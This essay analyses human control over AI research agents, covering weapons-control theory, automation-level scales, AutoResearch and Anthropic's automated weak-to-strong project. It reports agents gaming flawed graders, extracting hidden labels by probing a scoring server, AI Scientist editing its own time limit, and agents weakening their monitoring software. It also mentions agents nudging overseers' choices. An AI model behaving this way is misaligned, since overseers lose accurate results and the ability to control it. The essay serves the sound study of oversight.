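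However, an agent's conduct is hard to separate from its findings. An agent that always searches in the expected way will miss whatever requires an unusual approach, and some of the most useful findings are new ways of searching. An overseer could instead accept surprising steps as long as agents never do certain things, such as training on test questions or hiding failed runs. Testing can help predict whether agents will follow these rules, but only by estimating how many will break them. Even a rate of 1% would mean 300 rule-breakers among 30,000 agents.

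### A finding that is dangerous in itself

Suppose a company asks agents to find out why its monitors miss some attempts at sabotage. The agents follow every rule and cannot write outside their project folder, but they discover a short piece of text that makes any current model ignore its safeguards. Nobody has used the text yet, but anyone who has read it could, even if the file is later deleted. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 readers and 87% with 200.

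The company therefore has to limit the finding's spread before anyone knows what the finding is. It could seal off every project, but this would delay a lot of harmless work. To seal off only the risky ones, it needs some idea of what each project might reveal.

Roff and Moyes mention a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted research on recombinant DNA because they feared what the findings might lead to. This research combines genetic material from different organisms. The biologists could not predict any particular result, but they could tell that this line of work was riskier than most. They later resumed it under containment rules that were stricter for experiments they thought more dangerous.

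So the view that only conduct and reach matter is incomplete. People also need to predict roughly what kinds of harm a line of research could lead to, which requires much less than predicting its results. Such predictions will still fail when the dangerous finding comes from a project that everyone thought was dull.

### A method that exploits its measure

Suppose agents are looking for a training method that makes models less deceptive. An automatic grader counts the deceptive answers to 1,000 test questions, but it treats only false statements as deceptive, so it never counts vague answers. The agents try thousands of methods and keep the one with the lowest count, which teaches the model to answer "It's hard to say" to almost every question. The grader counts 5 deceptive answers, compared with 180 under the old method. A second team repeats the test on new questions and gets 6.

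The agents' conduct was perfectly predictable, since they kept the method with the best score, as instructed. Their reach was also limited, because the company quarantined the result until the second team confirmed it. The company still came to believe that an evasive model was honest. Predictable conduct and limited reach are not enough for control if the agents would have made the same choice whether or not the method made models honest.

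Automation makes such exploits much more likely. If one method in 1,000 exploits the flaw, a person who tries ten methods has a 1% chance of finding one that does. Agents that try 5,000 have a 99% chance, and they will select it whenever it scores better than the methods that really work, even if none of them intends to cheat. The AutoResearch tool evaluates changes with five-minute training runs, so it could similarly keep a change that speeds up early learning but harms a model trained for weeks.

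A large search also finds lucky scores. If agents test 1,000 methods that all do nothing, each count will typically differ from 180 by about 12, and the lowest will be around 141. Retesting that method on fresh questions would give a count of about 180, but it wouldn't expose the vague answers, because the grader would still have the same flaw. To catch those, somebody has to read some of the answers or add a measure with different weaknesses, such as how many questions the model answers usefully.

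The agents with the flawed grader have broken no rule, so a monitor can't look for a violation as it could with the deliberate cheating that Bowkis and colleagues describe on impossible coding tasks.

### Tracking as an alternative to prediction

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses a similar failure in image recognition. A program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and classified new pictures correctly. It was relying on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Anyone who knew this could have predicted its answers, including its wrong answer for a husky in the snow.

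Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to both the relevant people's reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would act differently if either changed. In the deception project, agents that tracked the facts would drop a method if they discovered that it only made models evasive. Agents that tracked the company's reasons would choose differently if the company wanted something other than honesty. The agents with the flawed grader would do neither, because they track only the count.

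The idea comes from a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Philosophers have long argued about whether people can be responsible for actions that have prior causes. Fischer and Ravizza hold that they can if they have "guidance control", which has two requirements. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing, for example. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the first requirement into their tracking condition and the second into their tracing condition.

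Fischer and Ravizza ask only for moderate responsiveness. The person must be able to recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise that they ought to go out and help a person in the street, but be unable to. A research agent fails in a similar way if it writes in its notes that the test data look contaminated and then reports the score anyway.

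A system can be predictable without tracking anything that matters. A landmine, which the ICRC counts as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon, explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. By contrast, the manager of a good human researcher can't predict what the researcher will find, but can be fairly sure that they would stop if an experiment put someone in danger and speak up if the measure was flawed. If so, Heyns's claim is too strong, because an unpredictable response can still be based on the right reasons.

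Tracking still requires prediction, because people have to predict how an agent would respond to reasons that have not come up yet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, though they allow for machines that are only reliable enough for a given purpose. A company could test responsiveness by running the same project twice, telling the agents in one run that evasive answers are unacceptable, and checking whether they choose another method. It could also leave evidence of the grader's flaw where the agents will find it. Such tests are worthwhile, but they only cover reasons that somebody has already thought of.

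### Reasons near to an action and far from it

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies tracking to cars that drive themselves part of the time. It orders reasons by how closely they influence the car's behavior. An intention to brake now is a proximal reason, a plan to get home safely is more distal, and laws and social norms are more distal still.

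In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and hit it, killing the Tesla's driver. The car responded well to proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had braked, but it did not respond to his plan to arrive alive. A car that responded to that plan could have pulled over in the emergency lane after detecting that he was ignoring its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can bring more human control if it makes the system respond better to the right reasons.

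They illustrate this with two simple rules. The car rules out any proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then acts on the most proximal reason left. In their example, Lucy insists on steering through fog, and her car follows her steering until she is about to hit a wreck, then swerves because a crash would conflict with her plan to get home. John reaches the same wreck and wants to drive on, but his car takes over and pulls off the road because he has a duty to help.

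In the deception project, lowering the count is a proximal reason, and making models honest is a distal one. Under these rules, the agents would reject the evasive method if they knew the distal reason. Baum and colleagues point out that human employees absorb such reasons through training, conversation and working life, whereas people have to spell them out for an AI agent beforehand.

The agents needn't do all of this themselves, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio require the system as a whole, including its people, to respond to reasons. An overseer who reads fifty answers and notices that they are all evasive can make up for the agents' failure to notice.

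The scale is still far from an engineering standard. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes it as abstract. The numerical score that Calvert and others have since proposed for automated cars evaluates tracing instead.

### When reasons don't settle the matter

Tracking assumes that people's reasons favour one course of action. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that they often don't. In an example Kozlovski borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between careers in law and as a clarinettist. There are good reasons for both, and neither is better overall. They aren't exactly equal either, because then a slightly higher salary in law would settle the question, and for many people it wouldn't.

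Kozlovski examines three ways to make tracking workable and finds that none of them solves this. One is to have systems respond only to good reasons, but the reasons for law and for the clarinet are all good. Another is to set moral boundaries on what a system may consider, which still leaves hard choices inside the boundaries. The third, the proximity scale, would settle every choice if each reason had an exact value, but that requires a common unit that may not exist. Kozlovski imagines an officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages, who weighs justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A computer could calculate an answer by assigning numbers to these considerations, but the numbers would be made up.

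This last criticism is only partly fair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that proximity is not an absolute value and that only the order of the reasons matters. But ordering the reasons doesn't help much when two of them are about equally distant from the action.

A designer can arbitrarily choose one precise meaning for a vague standard, or the system can decline to recommend anything. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that a person can create a new reason for one of the options by committing to it. Kozlovski leaves open whether any of these remedies would work for AI systems.

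The objection does not defeat tracking altogether. A system that never chooses an option the reasons rule out is still responding to them, even if its choice among the remaining options is arbitrary. This may be harmless in a single decision, but over many decisions it can give agents control of the direction of research. Suppose agents choose 1,000 times between two equally defensible lines of work and pick the same one 700 times. No single choice is wrong, and an overseer who checked ten choices and found seven the same would have no reason for suspicion. Only a count of all the choices would reveal the preference, which may not be one that any person holds.

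### New questions and disputed authority

Underdetermination is probably worse in research than in driving. Drivers know before they set off that they want to arrive alive, but people often have no view on a research question until the results come in, and an agent cannot track reasons that nobody has formed yet. For example, perhaps nobody at the company had considered whether a model that declines to answer is being honest before the evasive model existed.

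Agents can also influence which reasons people form. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to depend on people's reasons, but if agents write a persuasive summary, people's reasons may come to depend on the agents. The overseer and the agents will then agree, and the agents will appear to be tracking the overseer. In the trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people usually chose the option their agent secretly favoured. To distinguish tracking from this kind of influence, a company could ask overseers to write down what they want, and what would change their minds, before they see any results.

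People also disagree about whose reasons count. Suppose a method makes a model more honest but less helpful. The safety team may want to adopt it and the product team may not, and nobody has asked the users. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the reasons must be human, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concede that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. Traffic law settles many of these disputes for cars, but AI research has far less law. The distal end of the scale is therefore mostly company policy, and the agents' most distal reasons may come from the organisation with the most to gain from a quick result.

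Research is easier than driving in other respects. Scientists who disagree about which questions matter will still agree that a test is worthless if the model has trained on its answers. Reasons about evidence are often quite settled, so agents can track them even when the purpose of the work is in dispute. A research agent can also stop and ask, which a car can't safely do on a motorway.

A company can often avoid choosing between two experiments, unlike someone torn between a career in law and one playing the clarinet, because agents can run both and let people compare the results. It can't do this for a decision such as how much helpfulness to give up for honesty in its main model. More experiments can show the effects of each option, but if the reasons still don't favour either, somebody has to commit to one. An agent that makes that choice for people without telling them has not tracked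 anyone's commitment.

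## Control built in beforehand and control during the work

People can keep an agent from quietly making such choices in two ways, which the weapons debate calls control by design and control in use. Control by design consists of the limits and purposes that people build into a system before it runs, such as a rule that the agent must stop and ask when its instructions favour neither option. Control in use is supervision and correction while the system runs.

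Control built in beforehand and control during the work depend on each other. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* reports Marcel Dickow's version of the distinction. He counts the operator's interface as control by design, because it is a technical feature that makes human control possible, and the procedures around it as control in use. An operator can abort an attack only if an engineer has provided a way to do it.

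### A gun with a zone, a target type and a timetable

Suppose an army base protects itself with an automatic gun that shoots down rockets. Before switching it on, the commander limits it to the airspace within two kilometres, to objects that fly like rockets and are about to hit the base, and to the hours between midnight and five, when no aircraft are due. A rocket may arrive ten seconds after the radar detects it, so nobody approves individual shots. The crew watches for situations the commander didn't plan for, and switches the gun off if, for example, a damaged helicopter has to land at three in the morning.

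*Autonomous control is human control* (ICRC, 2018) describes the commander of such a system as making a broader, "more policy-like" decision, which software then applies to each target. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) told the UN experts in 2019 that design and continued supervision could provide meaningful human control over a system that only intercepts munitions. If the same system also fired back at the launcher, a person would first have to understand the situation there and make a legal judgement. The commander knows that the sky above the base is nearly empty at night but can't know who is standing next to the launcher, even though the software might select and attack targets in the same way in both cases.

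Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) similarly suggest that milder human control may be enough for some defensive weapons and in very limited environments. They doubt that one strict protocol can suit every weapon.

iPRAW points out that limits on time and place, which it calls "boxed autonomy", may reduce the harm a system does without making the system itself more predictable. A gun that mistakes geese for rockets will still do so within its two-kilometre limit. Likewise, an agent confined to an isolated test computer may still reach a false conclusion, and the isolation won't protect anyone who believes it.

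### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, two terms that policy documents often use interchangeably. As the paper defines it, control operates before or during a system's use, through technical measures or working procedures, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place afterwards or belongs to policy and management, and it often serves to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. It can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. For example, an alarm about a suspicious bank transfer can prevent a loss only if somebody can block the transfer.

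Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" for both, which is roughly what most writers on AI mean by "oversight". The two pairs of terms overlap as follows.

| Measure | Weapons terms | Manheim and Homewood's terms |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions, spending caps, automatic stops | Control by design | Control before deployment |
| Approving or redirecting an agent's steps as it works | Control in use | Control during deployment |
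| Watching a run and stepping in if it goes wrong | Control in use | Oversight that triggers control |
| Attacking a system before release to find its weaknesses | Part of control by design | Oversight before deployment |
| Auditing a finished run | Neither | Oversight after the fact |

Some of these boundaries depend on what counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspection is control if the inspector counts as part of the line, and oversight otherwise. They accept either description as long as the company makes clear what the inspection is supposed to achieve and how.

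The last row of the table matters most for research. Auditing an experiment can still prevent harm if it happens before anyone adopts the results, whereas auditing an attack comes too late for the people it killed. Research overseers can therefore rely on after-the-fact review much more than armies can.

### Limits set before an agent starts

The main limits people can set before a research agent starts work are its task, permissions, compute budget and stopping rules. AutoResearch, a small public tool in which an agent improves a training script, has a simple version of each. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) describes three files that matter. The human edits a file of plain-language instructions that specifies the task. The agent edits one file, containing the model and its training code. A third file prepares the data and calculates the score, and neither the human nor the agent is supposed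 to change it.

The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen before. A lower score means the model predicts text better. The agent discards any change that doesn't improve the score. The five-minute training runs allow about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. The fixed training time also makes the experiments comparable, since a change can't improve the score just by making the training run longer.

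*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy let an agent run for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. If a person spent twenty minutes on each experiment, reading all 700 would take 233 hours, while reading only the 20 successful changes would take less than seven. The automatic test therefore leaves few enough changes for one person to check, and they stay "reviewable", in Karpathy's word, because the agent edits only one file.

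The limits are less secure than they look, though. The rule against changing the scoring file is only an instruction. Karpathy also advises users to "disable all permissions" when they start the agent. He presumably means the prompts in which an agent asks before it acts, since an agent that waited for answers could not work all night. For a firmer limit, a user could calculate the score on a computer the agent can't reach.

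The task specification also has gaps. He and colleagues warn that an overnight search can worsen a model's performance in less common languages for a small gain on a narrow measure. They want people to decide beforehand which losses are unacceptable. For AutoResearch, someone who anticipated this loss could easily add a second score for each of ten languages and a rule that discards any change that worsens one of these scores by more than 1%.

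A compute budget saves money and limits how many chances agents get to find a method that exploits a flaw in the test. The reasons for stopping a project can include results that look too good. In the leaked evaluation, deceptive answers fell by 77%, so a rule that stopped any project after a fall of more than half would have halted that project. But the overseer looked at the result and approved it, so stopping would have helped only if the rule also required a specific check, such as comparing the test questions with the training data. The rule would also stop real breakthroughs, but those should be checked again anyway.

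These limits are easier to set for AutoResearch than for a large company. Its training process fits in 630 lines of code, whereas Kahn notes that the code for training a leading model is orders of magnitude longer. Karpathy expects every leading company to use the method and calls the remaining work "just engineering". He may be right about the speed of research, but a useful change to a large model could involve the data, the training code and the tests at once. An agent allowed to edit all three would have no equivalent of the one-file limit.

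### Anticipatory oversight

Limits on files and money don't cover most of what an organisation cares about. To cover the rest, Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, in which a person shapes the conditions under which an agent works instead of reviewing each action. The person writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the purposes of the work and the boundaries of what the agent may do. It also lists considerations for cases that no rule settles, and triggers that make the agent hand a decision back to a person.

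In the main example from Baum and colleagues, an agent manages a research group leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Anyone who approved the refusals one at a time would probably have approved them all. The leader discovers the pattern only by looking at the whole week, and then adds the duty to students to the agenda. Baum and colleagues call this cycle of specifying, running and inspecting a spiral, because each round makes the agenda more detailed.

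A similar pattern appears when research agents keep favouring one of two equally defensible lines of work. Once somebody notices it, giving the agents an agenda is a practical way to get them to track the reasons they have neglected.

The proposal requires technology that lets people express reasons with their exceptions, compare the agent's record with the agenda, and revise the agenda soon enough to affect what the agent does next. Revising the agenda in time gets harder as agents get faster. At 100 experiments a night, AutoResearch would run about 700 experiments under each version of its instructions if a person revised them once a week.

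Baum and colleagues see anticipatory oversight as an addition to live intervention, and the triggers determine when a person has to step in. They admit that the agenda and its inspection records could end up giving only an appearance of control. If the technology can't meet their three demands, they would rather postpone a high-risk deployment than lower the standard. Their account is a philosophical argument and includes no trial, and they restrict it to one person supervising one or more agents. It would need further work to cover agents that negotiate with one another or several people who share the supervision, which is how large research projects usually run.

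### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied the practical work of supervising agents. Working with the research institute Data & Society, they observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks. The fieldnotes they quote date from October to December 2025. The team gives agents the same tasks repeatedly under fixed conditions, then examines the results, logs and failures.

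Passi and Singh divide supervision into three practices. Steering takes place before a run and includes both hard limits and guidance, so it is mostly control by design. Other writers often use "steering" for corrections during a run. Real-time monitoring is control in use. After the agent has finished, post-hoc auditing reconstructs what it did.

One of the laboratory's cases shows why an audit has to cover more than the result. Researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off, and asked an agent to compare the flies' speed in the two conditions. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The lead researcher, whom the study calls Ryo, described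 it as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could easily have failed on another group of flies.

Audits of this kind take time. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents, had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. To answer this simple question, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking the agents for a summary is a poor substitute for reading the messages, because models' explanations of their own steps are often incomplete or wrong.

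Overseers who monitor an agent as it works face the same overload under time pressure. Passi and Singh recommend showing them a few telling signs instead of everything the agent does. Ryo used one such sign for a task about how flies walk. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so if a plot doesn't show the legs alternating, the analysis has gone wrong. Smaller errors may not show up in the plot, however. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the legs on the plot will still alternate.

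To steer the agent, the team had to decide how much of the method to put in the instructions. Detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test, as the team's supervisor put it, while brief ones left the agent to guess. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but the detailed version used more tokens and so cost more. Outside a test, supplying the method is often sensible, but a scientist who has to spell out every step saves little by delegating the work.

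Passi and Singh identify four components of effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it fails. Knowledge and intervention also appear in the weapons criteria, and observation is a useful addition. Passi and Singh find that builders mostly provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and confirmation prompts, because these are easier to make than a usable account of an agent's work.

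The study describes one laboratory in depth and doesn't show how common such failures are. It supports the claims about auditing and steering better than those about live monitoring, because the team did not watch its agents continuously. Ryo's plot illustrates what a monitor might show, but nobody tested whether an overseer would notice the sign in time during a fast run.

### Whether design can replace supervision

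Engineers can put all the control over a simple machine into its design when they can describe the relevant system and every situation in which its limits have to hold. Manheim and Homewood mention a car's fuel injectors, which operate much too quickly for a person to supervise and don't need supervision. The same approach may seem attractive for agents that work too fast for anyone to follow.

They can't describe research so completely, but some limits don't require them to. An agent without a network connection can't publish a dangerous finding online, whatever the finding is. Such a broad prohibition is the best argument for control by design, because it covers cases that nobody foresaw. It also makes the agent less useful, since it can't download a paper or rent more compute either. Each exception a company makes for convenience brings back some cases that somebody has to foresee.

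Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring supervision roughly by multiplying the share of risks it covers by the share of failures it detects and the share of those it repairs. If a set of automatic rules covers 90% of harmful situations, detects 99% of the failures in them and allows the company to repair 99% of what it detects, the product is about 88%. Perfect detection and repair would raise it only to 90%, because the rules don't apply to the remaining situations. Nobody knows whether the coverage is actually 90%, since that figure depends on situations nobody has thought of.

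Coverage can also shrink when people use a system differently. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take the wheel. This safeguard no longer works if the owner starts using the car to transport children. Similarly, limits that were adequate for agents experimenting on small models may be inadequate once somebody lets the same agents train the company's main model.

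Live supervision can't always cover the cases that rules set beforehand miss. Manheim and Homewood think it is not meaningful for AI-written changes to complex software, because even the developers often don't understand the effects of a change. Automated tests and formal proofs can check some of those changes instead. Harm may also occur before people can understand the problem and react. Whether they have enough time depends on the kind of harm as well as the agent's speed. An agent can delete a dataset in a second, so the dataset has to be protected beforehand by limiting the agent's permissions or keeping a backup. A badly planned training run that costs $2,000 an hour wastes $16,000 if the overseer notices after eight hours, a loss that a large company can afford. People therefore have time to supervise some decisions even when the agent is very fast.

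Agents that can edit their own limits may also do so, and they are then no longer under control by design. The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research, had a time limit on its experiments. Passi and Singh report that when some experiments ran over, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the software that monitored them.

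Agents also increasingly write such software as part of their ordinary work, and an innocent mistake in it may remove a limit that everyone relies on. A company could keep the most important limits in a small program that agents can't edit and that people read in full whenever it changes. If the program had 2,000 lines and a careful reviewer read 200 lines an hour, a complete review would take ten hours, which is feasible for a program that rarely changes. But a small program can enforce only simple limits, such as which files an agent can reach and how much it can spend, and can't determine whether one fly is a fair substitute for the group.

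Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages can't replace control at the point of use of a weapon, and that armed forces may have to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. Peter Asaro, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, welcomed the distinction between design and use but placed ultimate responsibility in the specific context in which someone uses force. Requiring human control at the point of use for all research would give up most of the benefit of fast agents, and a failed five-minute experiment on an isolated computer hardly warrants it. The requirement is more reasonable for the few actions that can change the limits on the agents. A company could let agents run thousands of small experiments at full speed, but make them wait for a person before they alter the software that confines them.

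## Scales that rank how much the machine does

Engineers use levels of automation to rank how much of a task a machine does without a person. The level can differ greatly between tasks at the same company, which might let agents run small experiments freely but make them wait for approval before they touch the software that confines them. Anthropic now publishes levels for its own research, which could be mistaken for a measure of how much control people have kept.

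### Ten levels for undersea robots

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale's ten levels run from the computer giving no help to the computer acting fully independently.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
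|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing until the person hands over a finished plan | All the deciding |
| 2 | Lists the options | Choosing |
| 3 | Lists the options and recommends one | Choosing, with advice |
| 4 | Picks one action | Deciding whether to do it |
| 5 | Picks an action and does it if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Picks an action and does it unless the person stops it in time | A veto before a deadline |
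| 7 | Does the whole job, then reports | Hearing about it |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it sees fit | Perhaps hearing about it |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most to a busy overseer, because it changes what happens when the overseer does nothing. If 24 results arrive in a day and the overseer reviews only 10, the other 14 wait at level 5 but go ahead unread at level 6.

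Above level 6, the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards. Research agents usually log everything they do, which could put them at level 7 or level 8, depending on whether an unread log counts as a report.

### Separate ratings for separate functions

A single rating doesn't suit a system that does some tasks alone and hardly contributes to others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore rate four functions separately in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A hospital monitor might score high on the first two and low on the others, since it collects and interprets readings but leaves the treatment to a doctor.

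Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers choose a level of automation for each function. In their main example, air traffic control, they would heavily automate the gathering and analysis of information if the equipment is reliable. For risky decisions, they would let the computer at most suggest an action.

An earlier experiment gives some support to rating functions separately. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people did a simulated control task in which the computer took over different functions and sometimes failed. Letting the computer carry out the chosen actions helped most while everything worked, but it made people worse at recovering from a failure. When the computer chose between the options, people had a lighter workload and were more aware of the situation. So a higher level of automation doesn't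 always leave people less informed, at least in a short simulation.

### Five levels for weapons

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted this kind of scale to weapons in *Staying in the Loop* (2016). At the first level, a person chooses the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it. At the fifth, the program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

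Unlike the engineers, Sharkey uses the levels to judge what is morally acceptable. He rejects the third level, human approval, because people tend to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it (automation bias). He considers the fourth worse because a short veto period leaves even less time for doubt. He accepts the first level only if the person also meets conditions much like those his committee set in 2014.

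Most approval of AI research agents' work resembles the level at which Sharkey draws the line, since the agents produce a result and a person approves it. His objection is weaker for research because an overseer can ask for another test, which a soldier often can't do. But it is no weaker for an overseer who never asks.

### Epoch AI's ratings for AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) applies levels to AI research. O\*NET is an American database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks, and economists use it to estimate which work AI could take over. Its tasks are too broad for studying AI research. For example, one task listed for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI company does.

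In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of more than sixty tasks, based on a literature review and brainstorming. The tasks fall into six phases, which OpenAI has since adopted for its own figures. One phase covers operations, such as monitoring training runs, maintaining hardware and keeping the service reliable for users. Each task has a rating for how far current AI automates it.

| Rating | Name | Division of the work |
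|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy for looking things up or polishing text, but the work is done as before |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, and a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
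| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and invites corrections. It also warns that future systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss. For example, agents may never need to write a memo for colleagues if they have another way to share what they know.

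Anthropic's index uses the same scale. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most specific tier. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned its level on the scale.

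IT之家 compares the levels to those for self-driving cars, which conveys the general idea but is misleading about level 4. A level 4 car needs nobody to watch it within the conditions it was built for, while level 4 on Epoch AI's scale requires a supervisor. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it means the computer picks an action that the person may ignore, and on Sharkey's, it means the person has limited time to veto the machine's choice. A rule that refers to "level 4" should specify the scale.

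### Nine agents and two researchers

Anthropic's April 2026 project is a good test case for the ratings because the paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describes who did what. Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel to look for ways to have a weak model supervise a strong one. The weak supervisor was an open model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the strong student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The student had to learn this from the supervisor's error-prone labels instead of the correct ones.

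Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It could post findings to a shared forum, store code where the other agents could find it, and send predictions to a remote server that returned a score. The correct labels were on the server, where the agents could not access them. People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction but no set workflow, because fixed steps had made earlier versions perform worse.

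The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap and the two researchers 23%, but they worked under different conditions. The researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, perhaps 112 hours of work between them, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent their own methods. The comparison shows what $18,000 of automated work can achieve on a problem like this, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an agent is a better researcher than a person.

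Without the starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 70% of the gap. A few vague suggestions from people therefore made a large difference to the result, though they would count as a tiny part of the work on any list of tasks.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On a mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On a coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some trained many copies of a model with different random starting points and kept whichever scored best.

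Other agents extracted the hidden labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Suppose the test had 1,000 questions and the gap was 20 percentage points. One more correct answer would raise accuracy by 0.1 points and the share of the gap recovered by 0.1/20, or 0.5 percentage points, which is enough to reveal the label. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of, which would have gained them at most 2.5 percentage points in this example. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

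*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's own summary, says the company detected and disqualified such entries. It also reports that the best honest method, when transferred, recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

In Anthropic's production system, a method from the project improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. This was the agents' most effective method according to the summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so nobody seems to have tried the 97% method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect their simple way of questioning the larger model explains the small improvement.

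Wen and colleagues draw fairly narrow conclusions. They chose a problem with one objective score, which most alignment problems lack, and their agents were especially good at finding tricks that suit one dataset or one model. Ideas from small models may also fail on large ones, though this limit may not hold in general. In Anthropic's follow-up of August 2026, agents searched for training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and it beat ideas from experienced researchers.

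### Rating the project

Nobody involved has published ratings for the April project, but Epoch AI's definitions are easy to apply to the description. The table assumes that people did their own parts without AI.

| Part of the project | Who did it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | 0 |
| Building the datasets and the scoring rule | People | 0 |
| Suggesting starting directions | People | 0 |
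| Proposing hypotheses | Agents | 5 |
| Designing and running experiments | Agents | 5 |
| Analysing results and choosing the next step | Agents | 5 |
| Sharing findings | Agents | 5 |
| Catching and disqualifying cheats | People | 0 |
| Testing methods on new data and in production | People | 0 |

The agents' parts rate 5 rather than 4 because nobody had to approve a hypothesis or an experiment. The average rating is 20/9, or 2.2, which is closest to "assists", a label that describes no part of the project. If AI in fact assisted people with all five of their parts, the average would be 3.3, closest to "collaborates", which would also describe no part. The average also depends on how finely someone divides the work. Splitting "designing and running experiments" into design, coding and running would raise it from 2.2 to 2.7, though the work was the same.

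The agents would rate high on all four functions in the model of Parasuraman and colleagues, because they gathered the scores, analysed them, decided what to try and tried it. The model does not cover what people contributed before and after that loop.

The table suggests that people did more than set the direction, which Anthropic later called "the only meaningful role a human played". They also looked for cheats and tested the methods elsewhere. Without these checks, the company would have had a less trustworthy number and no warning that it might not carry over. The April summary is more accurate in concluding that people must inspect both the results and the methods.

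### What a level reveals about the four conditions

In the leaked evaluation, agents did the work from a general request and a person approved it, which is level 4. The core of the April project was level 5. Judged by level alone, people had more control over the leaked evaluation than over the core of the April project.

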